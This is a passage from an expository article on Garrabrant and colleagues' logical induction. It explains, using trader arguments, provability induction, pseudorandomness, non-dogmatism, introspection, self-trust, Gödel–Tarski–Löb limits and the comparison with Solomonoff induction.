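If the price of some sentence did not converge, it might fall below 40 cents and rise above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader who bought one share at each low and sold it at the next high would exploit the market.

The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. Together they form a coherent probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the theory. Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that three conditions are enough for this, and a trader enforces each of them:

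- Theorems have a limiting price of 1. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share every day, as with "1+1=2" at 50 cents.
- Sentences that the theory refutes have a limiting price of 0. If one settled at 5 cents, a trader could sell a share every day.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices. Suppose φ settles at 30 cents, ψ at 40 cents and "φ or ψ" at only 60 cents. A trader buys the last for 60 cents and sells the other two for 70 cents. Once the proof is in, the payouts cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 10 cents a day.

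In the limit, then, the reasoner has the logical omniscience that ordinary probability theory demands from the start.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because Abram Demski had already published an algorithm with coherent limiting beliefs in 2012, and getting every theorem right eventually is even easier. A reasoner can give every sentence probability 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. But that reasoner's probability for a theorem is useless until it finds the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues see the main appeal of logical inductors as having reasonable beliefs sooner.

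### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

Suppose that a very slow program, prg, always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory cannot prove this in general. The theory can still prove it for any particular input, because a record of the program's run on that input is a proof. The sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time to write, but the deductive process might not confirm it until day 1 for n = 1, day 10 for n = 2, day 100 for n = 3, and, at that rate, day 1,000,000 for n = 7.

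A logical inductor does not have to wait that long. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, which means that a program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n, however hard it is to prove. The theorem that the paper calls provability induction states that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\varphi_n) = 1$$

The formula describes the price of the nth sentence on day n. For all large enough n, the inductor gives "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" a probability close to 1 by day n, no matter how much longer the program needs to finish.

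To see why, suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n fell below 95 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share on such a day, hold it until the deductive process confirmed the sentence, and then wait for the next such day. It would gain more than 5 cents each time and never risk more than a dollar. The same argument works for 99 cents or any figure below a dollar. For an efficiently computable sequence of false sentences that the theory refutes, a trader that sells instead of buying forces the prices to 0.

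Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan often produced without proof. After confirming enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one even if he couldn't prove it.

The nth sentence does not have to be paired with the nth day. If a program can write the sentences at one a day in polynomial time, it can also write them at two a day, or $n^2$ by day n, so the inductor learns to keep up with those rates too. Other theorems in the paper show that the inductor does not forget such a pattern once learned, and that if it would eventually raise every sentence in the sequence to a given probability, it learns to do so for the nth sentence by day n.

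### Digits that no trader can predict

Provability induction does not cover sequences that mix true and false sentences unpredictably. The paper's example is the sequence whose nth sentence is "the Ack(n,n)th decimal digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows extremely fast. Ack(3,3) is only 61, but Ack(4,4) is far too large to write out. Each sentence is short, and the deductive process will eventually settle it, but there is no known shortcut to the answer.

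To define what it means for such a sequence to look random, give the ith sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to infinity, and they must come from formulas like those that traders use, which a program can write in polynomial time and which may refer to market prices. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the ith sentence is a theorem and 0 if the theory refutes it. The sequence is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, for every such choice of weights,

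$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i\,t_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p$$

If the weights are all 0 or 1, they pick out some of the sentences. The definition then means that no efficient method can pick out infinitely many sentences that are true more often, or less often, than those in the sequence as a whole.

For any such sequence whose sentences are easy to write, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n converges to p. If the Ackermann digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, its probability for "the Ack(n,n)th digit is a 7" approaches 10%. No one has proved that they are this unpredictable, or even that a tenth of π's digits are 7s.

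Suppose the market instead kept offering these shares at 5 cents. Ten of them would cost 50 cents, and on average one of the ten would pay a dollar. A trader who bought whenever the price was that low would profit in the long run, because pseudorandomness ensures that the shares offered at that price don't pay less often than the rest. The trader must limit how many unsettled shares it holds at once. Until the deductive process reaches a digit, the share is worthless in some plausible world, so the trader's possible losses would be unbounded if it kept accumulating such shares.

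Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor can be uncertain about a digit of π at a very large position given by the Ackermann function. It assigns a probability near 10% to each possible value until it finds a better way to predict the digit, and each of these probabilities eventually converges to 0 or 1.

Reasonable prices can look wrong when the sentences are correlated. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence with blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, in which every sentence in the kth block is equivalent to "the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even". A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But each new block contains about nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so the overall share of true sentences jumps to 90% or more after a true block and drops to about 10% or less after a false one. The simple definition of pseudorandomness fails here because the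 frequency never converges. A broader definition considers only weightings whose bets are far enough apart for one answer to arrive before the next bet. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to show that the inductor's prices approach 50%.

For the same reason, the paper's calibration theorem is conditional. Among sentences to which the inductor assigns a probability of about 80%, the proportion that are true converges to about 80% if it converges at all. If the proportion never converges, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often.

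### Digits that a trader can compute

The result is different for the nth digit of π, because a program can compute that digit in time polynomial in n. The true sentences "the first decimal digit is 1", "the second is 4", "the third is 1" and so on therefore form an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so provability induction applies. For large n, a logical inductor must give the correct nth digit a probability close to 1 by day n, rather than 10%.

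A complaint from 2026 is that this asks too much of a bounded reasoner. An intelligent reasoner should learn that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3, because there is a general argument for it. The digits of π seem to have no such pattern, and knowing the first 99 doesn't help in guessing the next. On this view, a sensible reasoner would notice this and spread its probability evenly over the ten possible digits until it had some reason to compute a particular one. A logical inductor instead has to assign probability approaching 1 to the right answers for every sequence of questions that a polynomial-time program can generate, whether or not anyone cares about the answers.

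The complaint is only partly fair. The inductor can compute for longer than any of the traders, so the criterion does not require knowledge that the inductor had no time to work out. The criterion also allows any finite number of errors on each sequence. But it does not let the inductor decide that some computations are not worth doing, which is a weakness in a model of limited thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about".

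### Relations between unsettled sentences

The inductor may have learned that prg(7) is 0, 1 or 2, but not which. Its probabilities for the three outputs might depend on many kinds of partial evidence, but for large n, the prices of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" on day n must add up to nearly a dollar. If they added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each. Exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader would eventually pay out one dollar and keep 10 cents. If they added up to 90 cents, the trader could buy one share of each and make the same profit.

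The general result, *affine coherence*, covers every linear relation of this kind. Consider a weighted sum of sentences

$$A_n = c + a_1\varphi_1 + \cdots + a_k\varphi_k$$

where a trader can compute the sentences and coefficients for each n, and the total size of the coefficients stays below some fixed bound. Its value in a world, W(A_n), counts each true sentence as 1 and each false one as 0. Its price, P_n(A_n), uses the day's prices instead. Then

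$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_{W} W(A_n)\ \le\ \liminf_{n\to\infty} P_\infty(A_n)\ \le\ \liminf_{n\to\infty} P_n(A_n)$$

Here W ranges over the worlds consistent with the theory, "inf" is the lowest value in any of them, and "lim inf" is the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to. If the sum is at least b in every consistent world, its price on day n cannot stay noticeably below b. A matching inequality covers upper bounds. For the three outputs of prg, the sum is exactly 1 in every consistent world, so both bounds are 1 and the prices must add up to nearly 1. Provability induction is the special case where $A_n$ is a single theorem.

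The relation can also be an implication. Suppose prg outputs 0 on input n whenever a second program, helper, returns an error on n. The inductor learns to price "prg(n) = 0" at least as high as "helper(n) returns an error", with any shortfall shrinking to zero as n grows. In another of the paper's examples, exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The inductor learns to assign the seven sentences prices that add up to about 3, even as new evidence moves the individual prices.

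Affine coherence partly settles what to believe about an unproved implication. A logical inductor respects the implication early if it belongs to a sequence that is easy to write down. The theorem guarantees nothing about two isolated sentences on any particular day.

### Lasting doubt about undecidable sentences

Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted. One example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, which is undecidable from the usual axioms of set theory if those axioms are consistent. A logical inductor's price for such a sentence converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, by the *non-dogmatism* theorem.

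Suppose the price fell towards 0. A trader with one dollar could set aside 50 cents to buy a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents to buy another when it drops below 25 cents, then 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but it would buy infinitely many shares. Because the theory never refutes the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all these shares are worth a dollar each. The trader's highest plausible net worth would grow without limit, so it would exploit the market even though none of its shares ever paid out. A similar trader who sells shares stops the price from rising to 1.

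The paper also gives a bound on how close to 0 the limit can be. For any sentence φ that the theory does not refute,

$$P_\infty(\varphi) \ge C\,2^{-\kappa(\varphi)}$$

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for every sentence. The limiting price of an unproved sentence stays below 1 by at least the same amount. Simple sentences therefore have a larger guaranteed margin than complicated ones. All of this concerns the limit, and an inductor may price an undecidable sentence at 0 for any finite number of days.

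### The seventeen desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that various writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They claim that logical inductors have the first 12.

| | Desideratum | What it asks of the reasoner | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can compute and refine its beliefs | Yes |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | Its limiting beliefs obey the laws of probability | Yes |
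| 3 | Approximate coherence | Its beliefs roughly respect logical relations along the way | Yes |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | It falls back on frequencies when it has nothing better | Yes |
| 5 | Calibration | About 80% of its "80%" claims are true | Yes |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | It is not certain without a proof | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | It gives positive probability to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes |
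| 8 | Universal inductivity | Its limiting beliefs dominate Solomonoff's M | Yes |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | It has conditional probabilities that roughly follow Bayes' theorem | Yes |
| 10 | Introspection | It knows what it believes | Yes |
| 11 | Self-trust | It expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Yes |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | No one can run a Dutch book against it in practice | Yes |
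| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | It becomes certain of a universal claim as it sees all the instances | No |
| 14 | Efficiency | It runs fast enough to use | No |
| 15 | Decision rationality | It spends its computing time on claims that matter to a decision | No |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | It gives sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false | Unclear |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | It lets a new theory gain support from facts already known | Unclear |

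The algorithm is designed to satisfy only the first and twelfth of these properties, and the ten in between follow. Garrabrant and colleagues take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about logic, much as the Dutch book argument supports ordinary probability theory by deriving many rules from one. They accept that people may disagree about whether a property that holds only in the limit counts as met.

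A better algorithm might supply efficiency and decision rationality, but no computable reasoner can be both Gaifman inductive and coherent in the limit.

### Why no computable reasoner can learn every general law

The slow program shows how a logical inductor falls short of Gaifman inductivity. For each particular n, the inductor becomes certain that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2. But the theory cannot prove the claim that this holds for every n, so by non-dogmatism, the inductor's limiting probability for that claim stays below 1. The remaining probability lies on worlds consistent with the theory in which the claim is false, even though prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2 for every actual number n.

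*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, describes a prior over sentences that learns general laws. The prior satisfies the Gaifman condition, under which the probability of a universal law equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true. This leaves no probability for worlds in which every instance holds but the law fails. The prior also satisfies the Cournot condition, which requires, roughly, that every sentence true in some suitable model has positive probability.

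Together, these conditions are enough for learning. Suppose a law starts with a probability of 10%. The law implies its instances, so once some of them have turned out true, its new probability is 10% divided by the prior probability that those instances would all be true. If that prior probability is 50% for the first few instances, the law rises to 20%. As more instances turn out true, the prior probability of all the instances so far might fall to 20% and then 12%, which raises the law to 50% and then 83%. The Gaifman condition makes this prior probability approach 10%, so the probability of the law approaches 100%. The Cournot condition ensures that the law starts above 0%, because no evidence could raise it from 0%. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior with both properties exists, and that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for confirming every universal law that has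 a suitable model.

But no program can even approximate this prior. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed why in 2013, in a result that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released the following year. The result concerns Π₁ and Π₂ sentences. A Π₁ sentence has the form "for every x, P(x)", where a computer can check P for any given x. Goldbach's conjecture is an example. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that Q(x, y)", where a computer can check Q for any given x and y. The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it says that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable reasoner that converges to certainty about true Π₁ sentences, and is coherent in some plausible ways, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences.

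The conflict arises because the reasoner's probability converges to 1 for every true sentence that negates a Π₂ sentence. Such a negation has the form "there is an x such that for every y", as in "there is a last pair of twin primes". If it is true, some particular x makes the rest of it a true Π₁ sentence. The reasoner becomes certain of that Π₁ sentence and, by coherence, of the whole claim.

Suppose that the reasoner never gave a true Π₂ sentence a limiting probability below 10%. Every false sentence of the "there is an x" form would then end up at 90% or lower. A computer could run the reasoner and guess that a sentence was true whenever its current probability was above 95%, and for each sentence these guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. That would make the truth of sentences of this form limit-computable, which it is not. Some true Π₂ sentence must therefore end up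 below 10%, and the same argument works for 1% or any smaller positive figure.

Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski for the further consequence that no reasoner that is non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and even weakly coherent has a computable approximation. Hutter's prior is Gaifman inductive but has no computable approximation, so it fails the requirement of limit computability that Hutter later set with Leike. Logical inductors are computable but not Gaifman inductive. This has little effect on their predictions of the next output of prg, because they still learn to assign the right probability to each instance. It matters more when the question is the general law itself, such as whether a program will run forever. If the theory cannot settle that question, a logical inductor may end up 99% sure of the true answer, but the criterion does not guarantee even 50%.

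## What a logical inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor also prices sentences about its own prices. A theory such as Peano arithmetic can describe any computer program, including the inductor's market, so "On day 100, the price of Goldbach's conjecture is above 70 cents" is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic with its own price. Garrabrant and colleagues contrast this with logics of belief that add a special symbol for "the reasoner believes that".

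Traders with little computing time can bet on sentences about the market's prices, because they only have to describe the market's program, not run it. The theory can eventually prove what any given price was, as it can for the output of any program that finishes. But the proof is long, and in the standard example the deductive process reaches it well after the day the price was set. The market therefore can't rely on these proofs to have accurate beliefs about its prices on the day it sets them.

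### Knowing today's prices

The *introspection* theorem concerns sentences of the form "today's price of φ is between a and b". Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences $\varphi_n$, and choose margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero and are also easy to compute. There are then errors $\varepsilon_n$, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n

$$P_n(\text{"}a < P_n(\varphi_n) < b\text{"})\ \begin{cases} > 1-\varepsilon_n & \text{if } a+\delta_n < P_n(\varphi_n) < b-\delta_n\\ < \varepsilon_n & \text{if } P_n(\varphi_n) \le a-\delta_n \text{ or } P_n(\varphi_n)\ge b+\delta_n \end{cases}$$

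Suppose a is 60 cents, b is 80 cents and the margin on day 100 is 1 cent. If the price of $\varphi_{100}$ is between 61 and 79 cents, the inductor gives a high probability to the claim that the price is between 60 and 80 cents. If the price is 59 cents or less, or 81 cents or more, it gives the claim a low probability. The theorem guarantees nothing when the price is within a cent of either endpoint.

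The proof uses a trader whose formula refers to today's prices. The trader buys a full share in "the price of $\varphi_n$ is between 60 and 80 cents" when the price of $\varphi_n$ is well inside that range, a smaller fraction as the price nears either end, and nothing at the endpoints. It therefore buys shares only in true sentences. If those shares kept selling for less than 95 cents on days when the price of $\varphi_n$ was well inside the range, the trader would exploit the market.

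The inductor knows its prices on the day it sets them, but the theorem does not give a date by which $\varepsilon_n$ becomes small or guarantee anything about a single sentence on a particular day. The other theorems about self-knowledge have the same limitations.

### A sentence that is true when its price is low

Self-knowledge seems to invite paradox. Gödel's diagonal lemma, a method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves, supplies a sentence $\chi_n$ for each day n such that the theory proves

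$$\chi_n \leftrightarrow P_n(\chi_n) < 0.5$$

The sentence $\chi_n$ is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. It is therefore false at a price of a dollar, which represents certainty that it is true, and true at a price of zero, which represents certainty that it is false. Any price below 50 cents is more than 50 cents too low, and any price of 50 cents or more is at least 50 cents too high.

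Whatever the price, a trader whose demand jumped from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore gain at least 50 cents in some world if it traded an ordinary sentence, and in every world consistent with the theory if it traded $\chi_n$. The continuity requirement rules this trader out.

A continuous version of this trader moves steadily from buying a full share at 48 cents to selling one at 52 cents. If it were the only trader, MarketMaker would have to find a price at which the trader could gain no more than about 0.1 cents on day 10. At 49 cents, the trader would buy half a share and gain 25.5 cents if $\chi_{10}$ was true, so MarketMaker would reject that price. It would accept only prices within about 0.004 cents of 50 cents.

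The same idea shows that the price of $\chi_n$ on day n converges to 50 cents in every logical inductor. Suppose the price fell below 49 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a full share whenever the price was 49 cents or less, buying less as the price rose towards 50 cents and nothing from there up. Every share it bought would be in a true sentence, so it would gain more than 51 cents on each full share bought below 49 cents. By making only one bet at a time, it would keep its possible losses bounded while its gains grew without limit. A similar trader that sells shares shows that the price can't exceed 51 cents infinitely often. The argument still works if the one-cent margin is replaced by any smaller one, and the 50-cent threshold by any other strictly between 0 and 100 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result *paradox resistance*.

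A price of exactly 50 cents would make $\chi_n$ false, since the price would not be below 50 cents. If the market charged exactly 50 cents every day, a trader could profit by selling a share each day without looking at the price. If the market always charged slightly less than 50 cents, a trader could profit by buying every time. The price must therefore keep landing on both sides of the threshold, in a way that no efficiently computable trader can predict well enough to exploit. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about a half. If the threshold is 80 cents instead, the price converges to 80 cents and the proportion keeps returning to about 80%.

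For large n, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 to its price for $\chi_n$ being between 49.9 and 50.1 cents. But it assigns a probability of only about 50% to the price being below 50 cents, because that claim is equivalent to $\chi_n$. The introspection theorem allows this only if the price is within the margin $\delta_n$ of the threshold. The theorem holds for any easily computed margin, so the price must eventually stay within, for example, $2^{-n}$ dollars of 50 cents. After day n, anyone who computes that day's price precisely enough can tell whether $\chi_n$ was true, and the inductor's later prices for it converge to 0 or 1.

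A reasoner with coherent beliefs could not also have perfect introspection. If its probability for $\chi_n$ was below 50%, it would be certain of that, and therefore certain of $\chi_n$, so its probability would have to be 100%. If its probability was 50% or more, it would be certain that $\chi_n$ was false, so its probability would have to be 0%. Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* avoids this contradiction by letting some sentences have only a range of probabilities, possibly the whole range from 0% to 100%. A logical inductor instead gives every sentence a definite price but is slightly uncertain what that price is.

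A sentence that is true exactly when its price is *above* 50 cents raises a different difficulty. A price near a dollar makes it true, and a price near zero makes it false, so both prices are accurate. Some proposals treat an agent's actions as self-fulfilling beliefs of this kind.

### Trusting later prices

In ordinary probability theory, your current probability for a claim must equal the expected value of your future probability for it. Suppose a detective thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow's evidence will raise her probability that Miss Scarlet is the murderer to 90%, and an even chance that it will lower it to 30%. Her probability today must be 60%, the average of the two. A logical inductor has a similar property, although its beliefs change because it computes for longer and sees more theorems.

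To state it, Garrabrant and colleagues define what the inductor expects the value of an unknown number X between 0 and 1 to be:

$$E_n(X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} P_n(\text{"}X > i/n\text{"})$$

If the inductor is certain on day 10 that X is 0.37, it gives probability 1 to "X > 0", "X > 0.1", "X > 0.2" and "X > 0.3", and 0 to the other six sentences. Its expectation is then 0.4. The rounding error on day n is at most 1/n, so it approaches zero over time.

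The theorem of *no expected net update* states that, for any efficiently computable sequence of sentences,

$$P_n(\varphi_n) - E_n(\text{"}P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\text{"}) \to 0$$

where f(n) is a later day. It could be day n+1, day $2^n$, or the value of a much faster-growing function, as long as a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. For large n, the inductor's price today is close to the price it expects to set on that later day.

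Suppose the inductor priced $\varphi_n$ at 40 cents while expecting a later price of 60 cents. A trader could buy a share in $\varphi_n$ for 40 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a bundle of shares that pays the later price. On the later day, the trader could sell its share in $\varphi_n$ at that price and use the money to pay what it owes on the bundle. It would keep about 20 cents whatever the later price was. The theorem allows large price changes, as long as the inductor cannot predict their direction.

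The *self-trust* theorem concerns what the inductor would believe now if it learned that it was going to be confident later. Roughly,

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

The bar means "given that", and the curved line under the inequality sign allows for an error that shrinks to zero. Suppose the inductor assigns φ a probability of only 25%, but assigns a 20% probability to φ's price later being above 95 cents. It must then assign a probability of at least about 19% (95% of 20%) to φ being true and its later price being above 95 cents. The inductor therefore treats a high later price as justified, even though it currently gives φ a low probability.

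The exact theorem multiplies out the conditional probability:

$$E_n\big(\text{"}\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\text{"}\big)\ \gtrsim\ p_n\cdot E_n\big(\text{"}I_n\text{"}\big)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise. $I_n$ is 0 if the later price is at most $p_n$, and rises gradually to 1 as the later price moves a small distance above $p_n$. If the inductor's probability that the later price will exceed $p_n$ shrinks to zero, both sides go to zero, and the theorem puts little constraint on what the inductor would believe after such a surprising change of mind.

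A sharp cutoff would make the theorem false. Let φ be true exactly when its price on some later day is below 50 cents. If that price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not defer to the price. It doesn't, and its probability that φ is true and the later price is at least 50 cents tends to zero. But given only that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about 50%. The inductor therefore trusts its later beliefs in general, but can still recognise a paradox on which they will fail.

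### Consistency and programs that never stop

A logical inductor also forms beliefs about the theory that supplies its theorems. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, let the nth sentence in a sequence be "there is no proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic with at most f(n) symbols". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove each of these sentences by checking the finitely many strings of at most that length. The sentences are also easy to write down, so by provability induction, the probability that the inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the check would take far longer.

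The same argument works for stronger theories. An inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to trust the usual axioms of set theory for proofs of any such length, if those axioms are consistent.

A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well on these sentences, but it would also trust inconsistent theories until then. Given an efficiently computable sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

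The inductor remains uncertain whether Peano arithmetic is consistent in general. Arithmetic can neither prove nor refute that sentence, so by non-dogmatism its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. No theorem ever rules out the worlds that contain a "proof" of a contradiction whose length is a non-standard number, larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, and so on. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is useful, because someone can later add either the consistency of arithmetic or its negation as an assumption, and the inductor's conditional probabilities will still form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

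The inductor's beliefs about whether programs halt follow the same pattern. If a sequence of programs is easy to write down and all of them halt, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth program halting tends to one, however long the programs run. If none of them halts and the theory cannot prove it, the inductor keeps some probability on each one halting eventually, but its probability that the nth program halts within f(n) steps tends to zero for any computable f. This does not solve the halting problem, because it gives no way to decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

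### What Tarski, Gödel and Löb rule out

By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could construct a sentence that is true exactly when the formula classifies it as untrue. A formula of arithmetic can still define a market's prices, because prices are not truth values and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem does restrict how good the prices can become. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, even though formulas can define many functions that are not computable. If a formula could define such a function, then "the probability of φ is 1" would define truth. A logical inductor's limiting prices are definable, since a computer can approach them, so they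 cannot be 1 for every truth, and in fact they are 1 only for theorems.

A consistent theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The inductor becomes confident that the theory has no contradictions up to any length f(n), but this confidence is not a proof that the theory is consistent, and the inductor never becomes certain that it is.

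Löb's theorem limits how far a theory can trust its own proofs. If a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it already proves φ. A theory that proved this implication for every φ would therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is "0=1", because "if 0=1 is provable, then 0=1" amounts to a claim that the theory is consistent. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) concludes more generally that a theory cannot establish unrestricted trust in itself.

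A logical inductor's self-trust is weaker than the self-endorsement that Löb's theorem forbids. Conditional on its later price for φ being above 95 cents, the inductor gives φ a probability of about 95% or more, so φ could still be false. Löb's argument needs an implication that holds without exception, and even assigning φ probability 1 would be weaker than asserting that φ is true. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that a theory could consistently include the principle that everything it proves has probability 1. This principle resembles the forbidden self-endorsement but does not state that everything provable is true.

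### The reflection principle of 2013

The idea that probability could avoid these limits came before logical induction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed it at a MIRI workshop, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They showed that although a language cannot contain its own truth predicate, it can contain a symbol P for its own probability function. This function satisfies a *reflection principle*. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

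$$a < P(\varphi) < b \ \Longrightarrow\ P(\text{"}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{"}) = 1$$

The reasoner is certain, to any finite precision, of the probability it gives a sentence, but may be unsure of the exact value. A companion post, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, gives the example of a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 30%. The reasoner gives this sentence a probability of almost exactly 30%. It assigns a 30% chance to this probability being slightly under the threshold and a 70% chance to it being slightly over. But it is certain that the probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001.

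Christiano and colleagues preferred the 2013 principle to an older approach in which paradoxical sentences are neither true nor false. In languages that follow the older approach, no predicate can test whether a sentence lacks a truth value, and many unparadoxical statements about the language lack one too. The 2013 principle gives every sentence a probability, though some of these probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The researchers considered this a small drawback because most meaningful claims are uncertain anyway.

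The reflection principle holds exactly, whereas the introspection theorem allows margins and errors that shrink as the days pass. But the principle's proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable probability function exists, without showing how to compute one. Reflective oracles, which randomize their answers where a deterministic answer would lead to a contradiction, also depend on a fixed point. LIA does too, but its MarketMaker subroutine needs only an approximate fixed point, which it can find by search.

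Logical induction therefore gives up exactness to be computable. It does not need a built-in reflection principle or the symbol P added to the language, since introspection follows from the requirement that no efficient trader exploits the market. Because its beliefs develop over time, it can also address whether a reasoner should trust its future beliefs, a question that a single fixed probability function cannot express.

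The 2013 post left open whether reflection would overcome what it called the Löb obstacle to self-modification. An agent considering building a successor with the same axioms would like to rely on the successor's proofs, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that everything the successor proves is true. The self-trust theorem offers a probabilistic substitute for this guarantee that applies to the beliefs the same market will hold later, but it does not determine whether an agent should build the successor.

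## The view that logical induction replaces Solomonoff induction

Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim that their theory makes Solomonoff's obsolete. They compare their algorithm with his because both are ideals rather than practical methods. They expect logical inductors to serve as a "drop-in replacement" for models of reasoners that assume logical omniscience or perfect Bayesian updating, for instance in game theory and economics. Abram Demski and Garrabrant are more cautious in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of its environment. They call logical induction "an early attempt" at an analogue of Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty. In his 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism*, Demski challenges the idea that Bayes' rule is the only rational way to change beliefs.

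The view that logical induction replaces Solomonoff induction combines these claims with two theorems from the 2016 paper. The theorems compare M with a logical inductor's limiting prices when those prices are used to predict bits.

### Predicting bits with the limiting prices

One can add new symbols $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ to the language of arithmetic, each a sentence that the axioms do not mention, and let $b_i$ stand for "the ith bit is 1". The string 01101 then corresponds to the sentence "not $b_1$, and $b_2$, and $b_3$, and not $b_4$, and $b_5$". The limiting price of this sentence, written $P_\infty(01101)$, is the inductor's probability that the data begin with 01101. Limiting prices obey the laws of probability, so $P_\infty(x0)$ and $P_\infty(x1)$ add up to exactly $P_\infty(x)$, whereas $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ can add up to less than $M(x)$.

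The first theorem is that $P_\infty$ *dominates* M. For every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string x,

$$P_\infty(x) \ge C\,M(x)$$

A predictor's loss on x can be measured as $\log_2(1/p)$, where p is the probability it gave to x. The total loss of $P_\infty$ then exceeds M's by at most $\log_2(1/C)$, however long the sequence. If C were 1/1,000, this would be about 10 bits. M's total loss likewise exceeds that of each predictor ν in its own mixture by at most $\log_2(1/w_\nu)$, so the total loss of $P_\infty$ exceeds ν's by at most the sum of the two bounds. On data from a computable source, the predictions of $P_\infty$ therefore converge to the right ones, as M's do.

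The proof assumes that no constant C works and considers a series of traders, numbered by k, each starting with one dollar. Trader k computes rising estimates of M(x), which is possible because a computer can approximate M from below. It buys shares in "the data begin with x" when their price is less than 1/(2k+2) of the current estimate.

With k = 9, the trader pays less than a twentieth of the estimate. The estimates never exceed M(x), so each dollar buys shares with an average payout of at least 20 dollars, weighting the possible bit sequences by M. If no C works, there are always more such bargains, and the trader can keep buying until the average payout of its shares reaches 10 dollars. Some sequence must then pay at least 10 dollars. The new symbols do not appear in the axioms, so the deductive process never rules out that sequence, and the trader is at least 9 dollars ahead in a plausible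 world.

These traders may not exploit the market individually, but one trader can combine scaled-down copies of them: half of trader 4, a quarter of trader 16, an eighth of trader 64, and so on. The copies together can lose at most a dollar, while their separate gains reach at least $2, $4, $8, and so on. The combined trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the logical induction criterion.

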